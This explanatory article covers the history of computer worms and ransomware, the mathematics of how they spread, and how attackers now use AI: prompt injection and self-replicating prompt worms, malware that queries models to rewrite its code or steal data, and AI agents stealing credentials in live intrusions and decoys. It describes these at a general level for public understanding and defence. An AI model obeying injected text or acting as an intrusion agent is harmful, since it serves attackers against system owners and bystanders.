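# Computer viruses and malware in the age of capable AI

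## What are viruses, worms and other malware?

Malware, short for malicious software, is written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. It may destroy files, steal passwords, spy on a user or use the machine for somebody else's purposes, and some of it copies itself from one machine to the next. Programmers have written self-copying programs since at least the early 1980s, and until recently a person had to plan everything such a program would do. AI systems that write and run code are changing that, and they have also become targets.

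### Kinds of malware

A virus is one kind of malware, though people often use the word for all malware. It attaches itself to another program or file and runs when that program runs. It then looks for more programs to attach to, and it reaches new machines when people share infected files. A worm runs on its own, without a host file, and sends working copies of itself over a network.

Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, made this distinction and traced both words to science fiction, "worm" to the tapeworm programs in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) and "virus" to stories by David Gerrold. The first programs called "worms" were harmless ones that researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory built to spread useful work across many machines. In practice the categories overlap, since many worms of the early 2000s travelled as email attachments and started only when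 the recipient opened them.

A trojan passes for something the user wants, such as a game or an update, so the user installs it. It does not copy itself. Ransomware is defined by what it does after it arrives. It encrypts the owner's files, making them unreadable without a key, and demands money for the key. It can arrive through a trojan or a worm, or an intruder can install it by hand. Security researchers call the part of malware that does the intended harm its payload.

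A botnet is a group of infected machines under one attacker's command. A machine's owner may not notice the infection, because the malware mostly sits idle until the attacker uses it to send spam or to help knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The Storm Worm of 2007 spread by email and infected somewhere between one and fifty million machines, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its operators used the botnet to attack anti-spam websites and security companies.

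### The Morris worm

The first worm to disrupt the internet escaped its author's control within hours. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal. He released the worm on 2 November 1988, intending it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. To stop copies from piling up, he had it check whether a machine already held one. He also feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. Morris underestimated how often the worm would check, and machines filled with copies, slowed down and crashed, even though the worm had no destructive payload.

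The FBI, in *The Morris Worm*, estimates that the program hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. Once Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard arranged an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The message went out at 3:34 a.m., according to Spafford's chronology, but took well over a day to get through because the worm had overloaded the machines and network carrying it. Programmers at Berkeley had a first fix by 5 a.m., but it also spread slowly because some sites had disconnected from the network for safety. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

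### WannaCry, from flaw to outbreak

A vulnerability is a flaw or careless setting that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 relied on a vulnerability in an old Windows component for sharing files between machines. The component used a protocol first developed in 1983. Halstead and Righetti cite a figure of about 400 million systems with the flaw.

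An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that makes use of a vulnerability. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate jobs that take different skills. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did both for a flaw in Microsoft's software, which took nearly a year according to press reports. The agency then used the exploit, EternalBlue, for at least five years in surveillance and counterterrorism. Microsoft did not know about the flaw during that time, so it could not fix it. The flaw was therefore a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers begin to use it.

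A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. In early 2017 the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and on 14 March Microsoft released a patch, a software update that removes a vulnerability. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. When WannaCry struck on 12 May, the flaw was no longer a zero-day, and the patch had been available for 59 days. Microsoft confirmed in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that the attackers had used the stolen NSA exploits and that many computers around the world still lacked the patch.

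WannaCry was a worm with a ransomware payload. It encrypted files on each machine and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It spread without anyone having to click on anything, by searching the local network and random internet addresses for other machines with the same flaw. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public auditor, the National Audit Office, on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS).

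The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

Every infected NHS organisation had Windows machines that either lacked the patch or ran a version Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which the patch had been available since March. The NHS's IT body sent alerts in March and April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for Windows XP and other unsupported systems on the day of the attack, as Arizona Public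 Radio (2017) reported.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, stopped the WannaCry outbreak by accident. He ran a sample of the worm and saw it try to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year, because infected machines that contact such an address reveal how far an infection has spread. WannaCry shut itself down whenever the address answered, so the registration stopped new infections everywhere, about seven hours into the attack. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes the confusion that followed, including a few minutes when a colleague believed the registration had set the ransomware off.

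The reason WannaCry's creators included the check remains uncertain. Hutchins thought it was a botched attempt to detect that a researcher was studying the program. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) lists a deliberate off switch among several theories, and notes that someone was bound to register the address eventually because the practice is so common. Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again, so the patch was the lasting remedy.

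### NotPetya

Six weeks later, on 27 June 2017, a second worm, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. The attackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and reached its customers through software they already trusted. As NotPetya spread inside each organisation's network, it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched computer could bring down a network of patched ones. The screen showed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files.

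Halstead and Righetti infer from NotPetya's design that its creators meant to confine the damage to Ukraine, since the worm, unlike WannaCry, did not jump between separate networks. But company networks cross borders. The shipping firm Maersk had computers in Ukraine running M.E.Doc, and the worm spread through them to Maersk's systems elsewhere. It also hit Russian companies.

NotPetya may be the costliest cyberattack so far, and much of the cost fell on bystanders. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its most important clinical systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). In the same announcement, American prosecutors accused officers of Russian military intelligence of the attack, but no court has tested the charges.

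### Who launches worms

Between Morris and NotPetya, the typical author of a major worm changed from an individual hacker to a criminal group and then to a state. Halstead and Righetti trace this change through Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them appeared from 1999 to 2004. The study attributes three of those firmly to individual hackers (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser) and five more tentatively. Four have no known author, and one came from an organised group. Criminal groups launched the next two, the Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. The dataset lists no others until 2017, when WannaCry and NotPetya appeared. The study attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

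Early worms took little work to make. ILOVEYOU took perhaps two person-weeks and infected some 50 million machines in 2000. Like ILOVEYOU, most other worms of the time relied on email, and spreading that way became harder after Microsoft introduced spam filtering in 2003. Microsoft also began regular patching that year, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%.

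To spread widely, a worm now needed what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which requires no action by the user, gives a remote attacker high privileges on a machine, and works on software that more than ten million systems run. Very few organisations can produce one. The two big worms of 2017 both appeared within about ten weeks after the Shadow Brokers published such exploits.

This explanation is persuasive, but it rests on little data. The evidence for a trend towards states is two attacks in one year, and the list ends in 2023. The damage claims used to select worms for the list are also unreliable, as Johansmeyer and the GovAI paper both accept, though separate counts of infected machines support the general picture.

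A scarcity of exploits cannot fully explain why such damaging worms are rare either. After the leak, every hacker had access to EternalBlue, yet no individual produced a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most owners had patched their machines. The rest of the work of building a worm must therefore be hard too, and even WannaCry's state-backed programmers made many mistakes. Criminals also have reasons to hold back. Conficker infected about ten million machines and drew so much attention that the group behind it never dared to use the botnet for a major attack.

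### The AI terms

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces text, including program code. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. What the model learned in training stays in these numbers, and it can get newer information only from the text it receives while running. On its own, a model only outputs text, so it can write a command but cannot run it.

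An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act in a series of steps. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new text, which it uses to choose the next step. An agent repairing a website might read the error log, edit a file, restart the server and look at the log again. Breaking into a computer is also a series of steps in which each depends on the result of the last.

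The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and can matter as much as the model does. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observed that small models on long tasks lose track of what they have found and repeat failed attempts. A harness that stored discoveries and supplied relevant technical information when it was needed made up for much of this. Testing a model without a harness can therefore understate what it does with a good one.

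An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's hardware. Some capable open-weight models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

### Malware that uses AI and malware that attacks AI

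Malware can use AI in two ways: an attacker can have a language model write the code beforehand, or the malware can query a model while it runs. The most ambitious form is an AI-driven worm, which uses a language model to choose its attack on each machine it reaches. WannaCry spread through one flaw, which a single patch fixed. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm, confined to an isolated test network, that worked out a separate attack for each target, so fixing one flaw blocked only one of its routes.

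Malware can also attack AI systems. An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter a prompt injection, which is text an attacker places where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A prompt injection that also makes each agent pass the same text on to others is a prompt worm. Researchers have already tested self-replicating prompts on AI email assistants. Attackers can also use conventional malware against the computers on which companies train and run their models, because these have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other computers.

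## Why is an unprotected machine attacked so quickly?

Attackers find machines with automated programs called scanners, so they do not need to choose a machine or even know beforehand that it exists. Every machine connected directly to the internet has a numerical address, and scanners try these addresses in order or at random. A scanner sends each address a short message, called a probe, to check whether a machine there offers a particular service, such as file sharing or remote login. If one does, the scanner can immediately try an exploit or a list of common passwords. A new home computer therefore receives much the same probes as a company's server.

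### The arithmetic of scanning

IPv4, the older and still widely used address system, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.29 billion. If 10,000 infected machines each try 100 random addresses a second, they try a million addresses a second in total, and any given address receives a probe about every 72 minutes on average. With 100,000 infected machines, the average falls to about 7 minutes. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated that a worm could easily exceed 100 tries a second even over a poor connection, because a 40-byte probe is enough to find out whether a service is there.

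Because the scanners pick addresses at random, the first probe reaches some machines later than others. A machine has a 63% chance of being probed within the average gap between probes, and a 95% chance within three times that gap. Even with only 10,000 scanning machines, few addresses would go four hours without a probe.

Measured traffic is of the same order of magnitude. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports data from a network telescope, a large block of addresses that researchers monitor for uninvited traffic. The telescope had 4.7 million addresses and received 1.1 million packets (small units of network data) a minute between July 2016 and February 2017. That is about one packet per address every four minutes, though not all of the traffic was hostile.

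Few scanners cover the whole internet on their own. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) tracked scanning from December 2025 for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. Three quarters of the scanning machines each contacted fewer than 215 of the monitored addresses. But many of these partial scans overlapped, so one monitoring point recorded an average of 35,195 exploit-related events a day over the month.

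Scanning for a flaw also continues long after the flaw becomes public. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) found that the count of machines scanning for Log4Shell, a flaw made public in 2021, rose almost linearly throughout the observation period. An old, unpatched system connected to the internet today still faces scanners looking for old flaws.

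### Survival time

The Internet Storm Center, a monitoring group at the SANS Institute (a security training organisation), used such traffic to estimate how long an unpatched machine lasts online, which it called survival time. *Study* (Loney and Lemos, 2004) reported that the estimate fell from about 40 minutes in 2003 to about 20 minutes in August 2004, which was too short to download the patches that would have protected the machine. The estimate had risen to almost half an hour by December 2004, according to eWeek's *Honeypot Project*, but was down to about four minutes by July 2008. *Survival Time on the Internet* (Hutcheson, 2008) defended the four-minute figure as accurate for most home users with internet-facing machines.

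The data came from several thousand volunteers in more than 70 countries, who reported the unwanted traffic reaching their networks. The center calculated the average time between reports for a single address. Government Technology reported that in 2004 the center was receiving over a billion reports a month from organisations with more than 500,000 addresses. That is roughly 2,000 reports per address per month, or one every 22 minutes, which is close to the published figure of 20 minutes.

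This calculation is based on probes, not infections. The SANS Internet Storm Center acknowledges that linking the two requires assuming that most of the reports come from malware trying to spread and that such a probe would infect an unpatched system. But a probe may look for a service the machine does not run. The time between probes also varies by network. Some internet providers block the channels that worms commonly use, which lengthens the gap, while machines in data centres receive extra scans.

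In tests, the time that real machines survived varied widely. An administrator at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst connected two unpatched computers in 2004, and attackers compromised both within 20 minutes, Loney and Lemos report. In a test by the firm AvanteGarde the same year, several versions of Windows lasted an average of four minutes, according to Network Computing. The Honeynet Project, a non-profit group that puts vulnerable machines online as honeypots, had several Windows machines compromised within minutes, but two others in Brazil lasted several months before worms infected them.

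The German Honeynet Project most directly challenged the four-minute figure. It put the average time to compromise at just under 1,000 minutes, or about 16 hours, as Computerworld's *ISC* reported in 2008. According to a description quoted in Slashdot's *Estimating the Time-To-Own of an Unpatched Windows PC*, its honeypots were programs that imitated well-known flaws, and the project measured the time until an attack caused one to download its first piece of malware. This is much closer to measuring infection than the four-minute figure is. If both figures had applied to the same network, only about one probe in 250 would have delivered malware.

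The 16-hour figure could also be too high or too low. A program that imitates only known flaws misses attacks on other flaws, so a real machine might be compromised sooner. But the honeypots imitated flaws that newer versions of Windows no longer had, so a typical computer of 2008 might last much longer. Hutcheson's post also describes a separate experiment in which the researcher Neal Krawetz exposed the management pages of several brands of home router and cable modem to the internet for a week, and nobody broke into any of them.

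*Off-topic*, a post on the ipSpace networking blog, dismissed survival time altogether. It argued that the center had measured the time between probes, which is important, but mislabeled it as survival time. The post also pointed out that Service Pack 2 for Windows XP had removed most of the problem in August 2004, four years before the alarming 2008 figure.

The first criticism is correct, and the center's own definition supports it. The second holds for computers bought after 2004, but people who reinstalled Windows from an older disc had to go online unprotected to download the update. The critics and the researchers gave similar practical advice. Thorsten Holz of the German project, whose estimate was about 250 times longer than the center's, still told owners to patch a system before connecting it.

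### What firewalls, shared addresses and updates changed

A firewall controls which network traffic may pass. Early copies of Windows XP ran several services that listened for connections from other machines, and the built-in firewall was off, so a probe could reach a flawed service directly. Service Pack 2 turned on the firewall, which discards unsolicited incoming connections, so a scanner cannot reach a flaw even if one exists. The Storm Center says that a simple firewall prevents almost all of the attacks the center counts.

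Home routers gave similar protection, largely as a side effect of sharing addresses. An internet provider usually gives a household one public IPv4 address, and the router shares it among the devices in the home, a method called network address translation. When a laptop requests a web page, the router records the request so that it can pass the answer back to the laptop. A probe from outside matches no recorded request, so the router has no device to send it to and drops it, unless the owner has set up a rule to let such traffic in.

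Automatic updates reduced the number of machines with a known flaw. Software makers also shipped safer default settings, and the Honeynet Project saw the effect on Linux, a free operating system. Among honeypots that stayed online for at least two months, attackers compromised three of five running Red Hat 7.3, one of eight running the newer Red Hat 9, and neither of the two running Fedora Core 1, the most recent. The samples are tiny, but they fit the group's explanation that default installations were becoming more secure.

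These protections stop unrequested connections from outside, but they do much less against an infected email attachment or an infected machine already inside the network. The Nimda worm of September 2001 got behind many firewalls because it spread by email and through infected web pages as well as by scanning. Code Red II, released a month earlier, sent seven of every eight probes to addresses numerically close to that of the machine it had infected. Once inside an organisation, it could spread quickly among machines that the firewall had shielded.

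### The growth equation

A worm adds to the scanning as it spreads, because each machine it infects starts looking for others. Staniford and colleagues described this with an equation long familiar from the study of epidemics. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and s the number of random addresses that each infected machine tries per second. The chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine is N divided by 2^32. At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine therefore finds new victims at the rate

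K = s × N / 2^32 per second.

As the outbreak proceeds, more and more of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm. If i is the infected fraction of the vulnerable machines, only a share (1 − i) of these finds are new. The infected fraction thus grows at the rate

di/dt = K i (1 − i).

While i is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/K. Growth is fastest when half the machines are infected, then slows because most of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected. The infected fraction plotted over time forms an S-shaped curve.

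For simplicity, the equation assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that every copy scans equally fast, and that nobody patches, cleans or disconnects a machine during the outbreak. It also leaves out spread inside private networks. An outbreak can die out if owners remove the worm faster than it infects new machines, but this version of the equation does not allow for that.

Staniford and colleagues used Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 web servers on 19 July 2001, to test a model of how worms spread. An earlier version had barely spread because a programming error made every copy generate the same lists of "random" addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that others had already tried. Once that error was fixed, the worm's spread closely followed the predicted curve. The curve that best fit the number of probes reaching one organisation had K = 1.8 per hour,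 meaning that each infected server found 1.8 others an hour at first.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of research slides, gives Code Red's scanning speed as about six addresses a second. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, that speed also gives K = 1.8 per hour, which is a separate check on the value.

The worm was programmed to stop at midnight, and it became active again on 1 August. This time K was only about 0.7. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in eleven days, leaving a little under 40% of the original number.

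### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, showed how much scanning speed matters. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that had been patched the previous summer. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that served as both probe and exploit, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for each machine to answer before attacking it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average of about 4,000 copies a second from each infected machine in the early phase.

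Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses. With about 75,000 vulnerable machines and 4,000 scans a second, K is 0.07 per second, and the equation predicts that the number of infections doubles every 10 seconds. They estimated 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. Part of the difference may come from the count of machines, which they describe as a lower bound. About 88,000 vulnerable machines would bring the prediction down to 8.5 seconds.

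The agreement is only approximate, however. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each copy found about seven new victims a minute, and they treated this as equivalent to their doubling time. In the equation, seven a minute gives a doubling time of about six seconds. The model therefore predicts Slammer's speed to within a factor of two, which is still good for a formula with only two inputs.

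The equation also predicts that Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of the vulnerable ones in a little over three minutes. The real worm took up to ten minutes because its own traffic clogged the networks it spread through. It reached its top speed of more than 55 million scans a second after about three minutes, and from then on its copies competed for bandwidth.

Slammer had no destructive payload, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and knocked out cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the traffic also disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved their networks but prevented almost no infections, because Slammer had already reached nearly all the machines it would infect.

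Fast worms also make less common software worth attacking. A worm spreads more slowly when fewer machines have the flaw. Before Slammer, this gave some protection to programs with 20,000 or fewer users online. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

### Mirai and household devices

By 2016 most home computers sat behind a router and a firewall, but security cameras, video recorders and the routers themselves were often directly reachable from the internet, with a factory-set password that the owner had never changed. Mirai, a worm-like program that built a botnet out of such devices, at first relied on these passwords rather than on software flaws. It scanned for devices that offered remote login and tried ten username and password pairs on each, drawn at random from a list of 62. When a pair worked, Mirai reported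 the device to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed the malware.

Antonakakis and colleagues traced the Mirai outbreak to 1 August 2016. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours, doubling every 75 minutes early on. It spread far more slowly than Slammer. Most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate, probably because they had weak processors and slow connections. The botnet still held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after someone added an exploit for certain home routers.

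The network telescope recorded 116 billion Mirai probes over seven months, or about one every 12 minutes at each address it monitored. Mirai tried only ten of its 62 logins each time, so a device that accepted one of the 62 would have let in roughly one attempt in six. A camera with such a login would probably have lasted an hour or two. This estimate is rough because Mirai's scanning rate varied and later versions looked for other weaknesses, but unlike the Storm Center's figure, it accounts for failed probes.

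Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again. Many devices also had no practical way to receive security patches. Telefónica Colombia's network was once the most infected, but its infections had fallen by 98.5% by February 2017, which suggests that the company intervened.

Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. An attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs's site exceeded 600 gigabits a second, and another temporarily crippled Dyn, a company that helped browsers find many well-known websites. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks, many of them by rival groups that had adapted Mirai after its source code became public. They could identify the type or maker of only about a third of the infected devices, and most of those were cameras, video recorders and home routers.

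Home routers shielded the computers behind them from scanners, but they also became targets themselves. The routers Krawetz tested for a week in 2008 survived, but the test covered only a few brands and came before anyone had built a botnet on Mirai's scale from devices with default passwords.

### Decoys in 2025 and 2026

Recent honeypots still receive their first contact within minutes. *Honeypot Captured Credentials and Executed Commands* (2025) reports that one hobbyist's decoy login server received its first visitor in under five minutes and collected hundreds of usernames and passwords within a few hours. This measures login attempts, just as the Storm Center measured probes, so it doesn't show how long a server with a strong password would last.

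Attackers now also scan for AI servers. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware often use Ollama, a program that lets other software send requests to a model. It does not ask for a password by default, so if it is exposed to the internet, anyone can use the model, and sometimes delete or replace it. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites one search that found nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and a study that counted 152,137 over almost a year.

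To see who visits such servers, Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys gave Ollama's usual replies but had no model behind them. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only checked which models or software version the server had. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as small sums, and were probably sent to check whether a working model was there.

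Elzer and colleagues did not count all of this as attack, because legitimate research services also scan the internet. But they found clear attempts to read password files, steal cloud credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Some visitors tried to alter a model so that it would ask its users for Bitcoin. Others tried to download models with their safety refusals removed, which they could then have run on somebody else's hardware. None of these attempts could succeed against an imitation, so the study measures what attackers try, not how often they get in.

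*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Vectoral, a fraud-detection company. Its 14 decoys posed as carelessly exposed installations of Ollama and two related products. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to produce anything. As in the Ollama study, most of the requests were checking what was available.

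The clearest evidence that attacks are coming faster is from MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys run by the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). In 2024, the median time before someone tried to exploit an AI-related flaw on a new decoy was 19.5 hours. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that the median fell to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. Attempts also rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median is a better measure of the change because the total also depends on how many decoys are online and how often each attacker tries again.

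Attacks have also become faster after the first contact. AWS set up one decoy as a server that connects AI models to outside tools, and included a fake tool that handed out cloud credentials. An AI agent picked out that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the list of tools and was testing the credentials within ten seconds, according to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). It carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes with almost no human help. It tried five ways of copying out the test data, switching to another when one failed.

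The decoy exposed its credentials on purpose, so the case shows how quickly an intruder can act once inside, but it doesn't show that the intruder could break into a well-protected machine. Sekoia, a security company, ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and there too an intruder stole the credentials and tried to misuse the decoy's AI agent. AWS's security team found that such attacks still depend on leaked credentials and careless settings. Attackers exploited the same weaknesses before they had AI agents, but they had to carry out the steps by hand.

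## How are attackers already using AI in malware?

Attackers use AI in three main ways. Most often, they ask a language model to help write malware or find a vulnerability, and the model plays no part in the attack itself. Some malware contacts a model while running on the victim's machine. And some attackers let AI agents carry out steps of a live intrusion, such as searching a network for passwords.

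Much of the evidence comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hacking groups and reports every few months on how they use AI. In November 2025 it described partly unfinished malware. A year later it described a system that turned security patches into attacks without anyone directing the steps.

### Help with writing malware

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 of these accounts sought help developing malware, and users of about 65% of the accounts wanted to make code harder for security software to recognise. Only 54 accounts involved using Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

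Most of these people therefore used AI to prepare attacks, but this began to change during the year. Between the first and second halves, requests for help with building tools fell by 12%, while requests about finding the user accounts on a network, which attackers usually do after getting in, rose by 8.9%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

The rating is Anthropic's own, and Claude graded one component of it, the attacker's technical skill. Leaving that component out hardly changed the ranking. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they selected accounts for which they had enough detail. The sample is good evidence of what attackers ask for, but it can't show how many attackers use AI.

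### Malware that calls a model

Hacking groups had used Google's Gemini model mostly for productivity gains until January 2025, according to Google. In November 2025, a report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a new kind of malware that sends requests to a model during an attack. Google called the approach "still nascent", and three of the programs it described show how uneven the early attempts were.

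The malware PROMPTFLUX sent Gemini prompts to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The part that would have replaced the old code with the new was switched off, and the program could not break into a machine. It was apparently still in development.

APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, used the malware PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator while it used a hosted model to write commands that collected information about the infected machine and copied documents. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of the GTIG team, presents it as the first such malware in live operations.

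Attackers also used QUIETVAULT in real attacks, to steal login tokens from software developers. If a victim had AI tools installed, the malware used them to search the machine for more secrets.

All of this malware depended on access that someone else could withdraw. A program that uses a model on a company's servers must send a key, which works like a password and identifies an account. If the company cancels the key, every copy of the malware that relies on it loses its AI functions at once. WannaCry had a similar weakness in the web address it checked. PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model, which APT28 could have run on its own hardware, but it reached the model through a hosting service that could cut it off.

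QUIETVAULT partly avoided the problem by using the victim's access to AI tools. Cancelling the victim's account would stop the malware's requests but also the victim's own work, so the provider would have to recognise and refuse the malicious requests. This part of QUIETVAULT could not work on a machine without AI tools.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET. The malware sent Gemini a description of what was on the phone's screen, and Gemini replied with where to tap or swipe. PROMPTSPY used these replies to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps. Its operators could replace its Gemini key remotely, so cancelling one key would not cut off its access to Gemini for long.

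PROMPTSPY also made better use of a model than PROMPTSTEAL did, because screen layouts differ from phone to phone and a fixed list of taps that works on one may fail on another. A programmer could have written PROMPTSTEAL's commands in advance, though anyone who examined the file could then have seen them. The goal that PROMPTSPY sent to Gemini was separate from the rest of its instructions, so Google inferred that its developers meant it to do other tasks as well. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing the malware in its official app store.

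### A zero-day found with AI

The May report's main new finding was a zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker skip two-factor authentication (the check after the password, such as a code from a phone) in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web browser. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan and thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use.

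Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit itself. The code was laid out as neatly as a textbook example, with many explanatory notes, and included an official-looking but invented severity score for the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, though it does not think the model was Gemini. SiliconANGLE later called this the first confirmed case, a slightly stronger claim than Google's.

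The style of the code is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that a model found the flaw. Google's argument that a model found it is based on the kind of flaw it was. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted the program's own security rule. Conventional testing tools mostly check for crashes and unsafe handling of data, but this program worked as written. A language model can infer from the code what the developer intended and detect the contradiction. A model could therefore plausibly have found the flaw, but a skilled person could have found it too.

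Criminals got this zero-day with AI, but it was much less powerful than EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, so it does not meet GovAI's definition of an elite exploit and could not have carried a worm across the internet.

The same report found AI-written code in finished malware. Groups linked to Russia used two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless filler code meant to hide what the programs did. LONGSTREAM's code checked in 32 places whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Comments in CANFAIL's code marked certain parts as unused, which suggests that nobody had cleaned up what the model wrote.

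Google also saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm, choosing between scanning tools based on what earlier scans had found.

### AI agents in live intrusions

Six months earlier, Anthropic had described a more extensive use of agents in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 it had detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude then searched for exposed services, used a flaw in a public web server to reach an internal network, collected login keys and used them to move between systems. People set the strategy,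 and a person directed the final download of the stolen data.

The group's methods were ordinary. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, about the same number as they found in each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. They gave the campaign the highest possible risk score because its harness let the model work through much of the attack without waiting for instructions.

GTIG's September 2026 report showed criminals working in a similar way. One attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in under six hours, CyberInsider reported. However, GTIG had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. GTIG had seen an espionage group with alleged links to China use Gemini to design such a system,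 but the group only got as far as trying to build it.

Two months later, GTIG had found such a system, called exploit_agent, whose operator had left its server exposed to the internet. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that several agents, connected to both commercial and locally run models, compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch to find where the flaw had been. The system then drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

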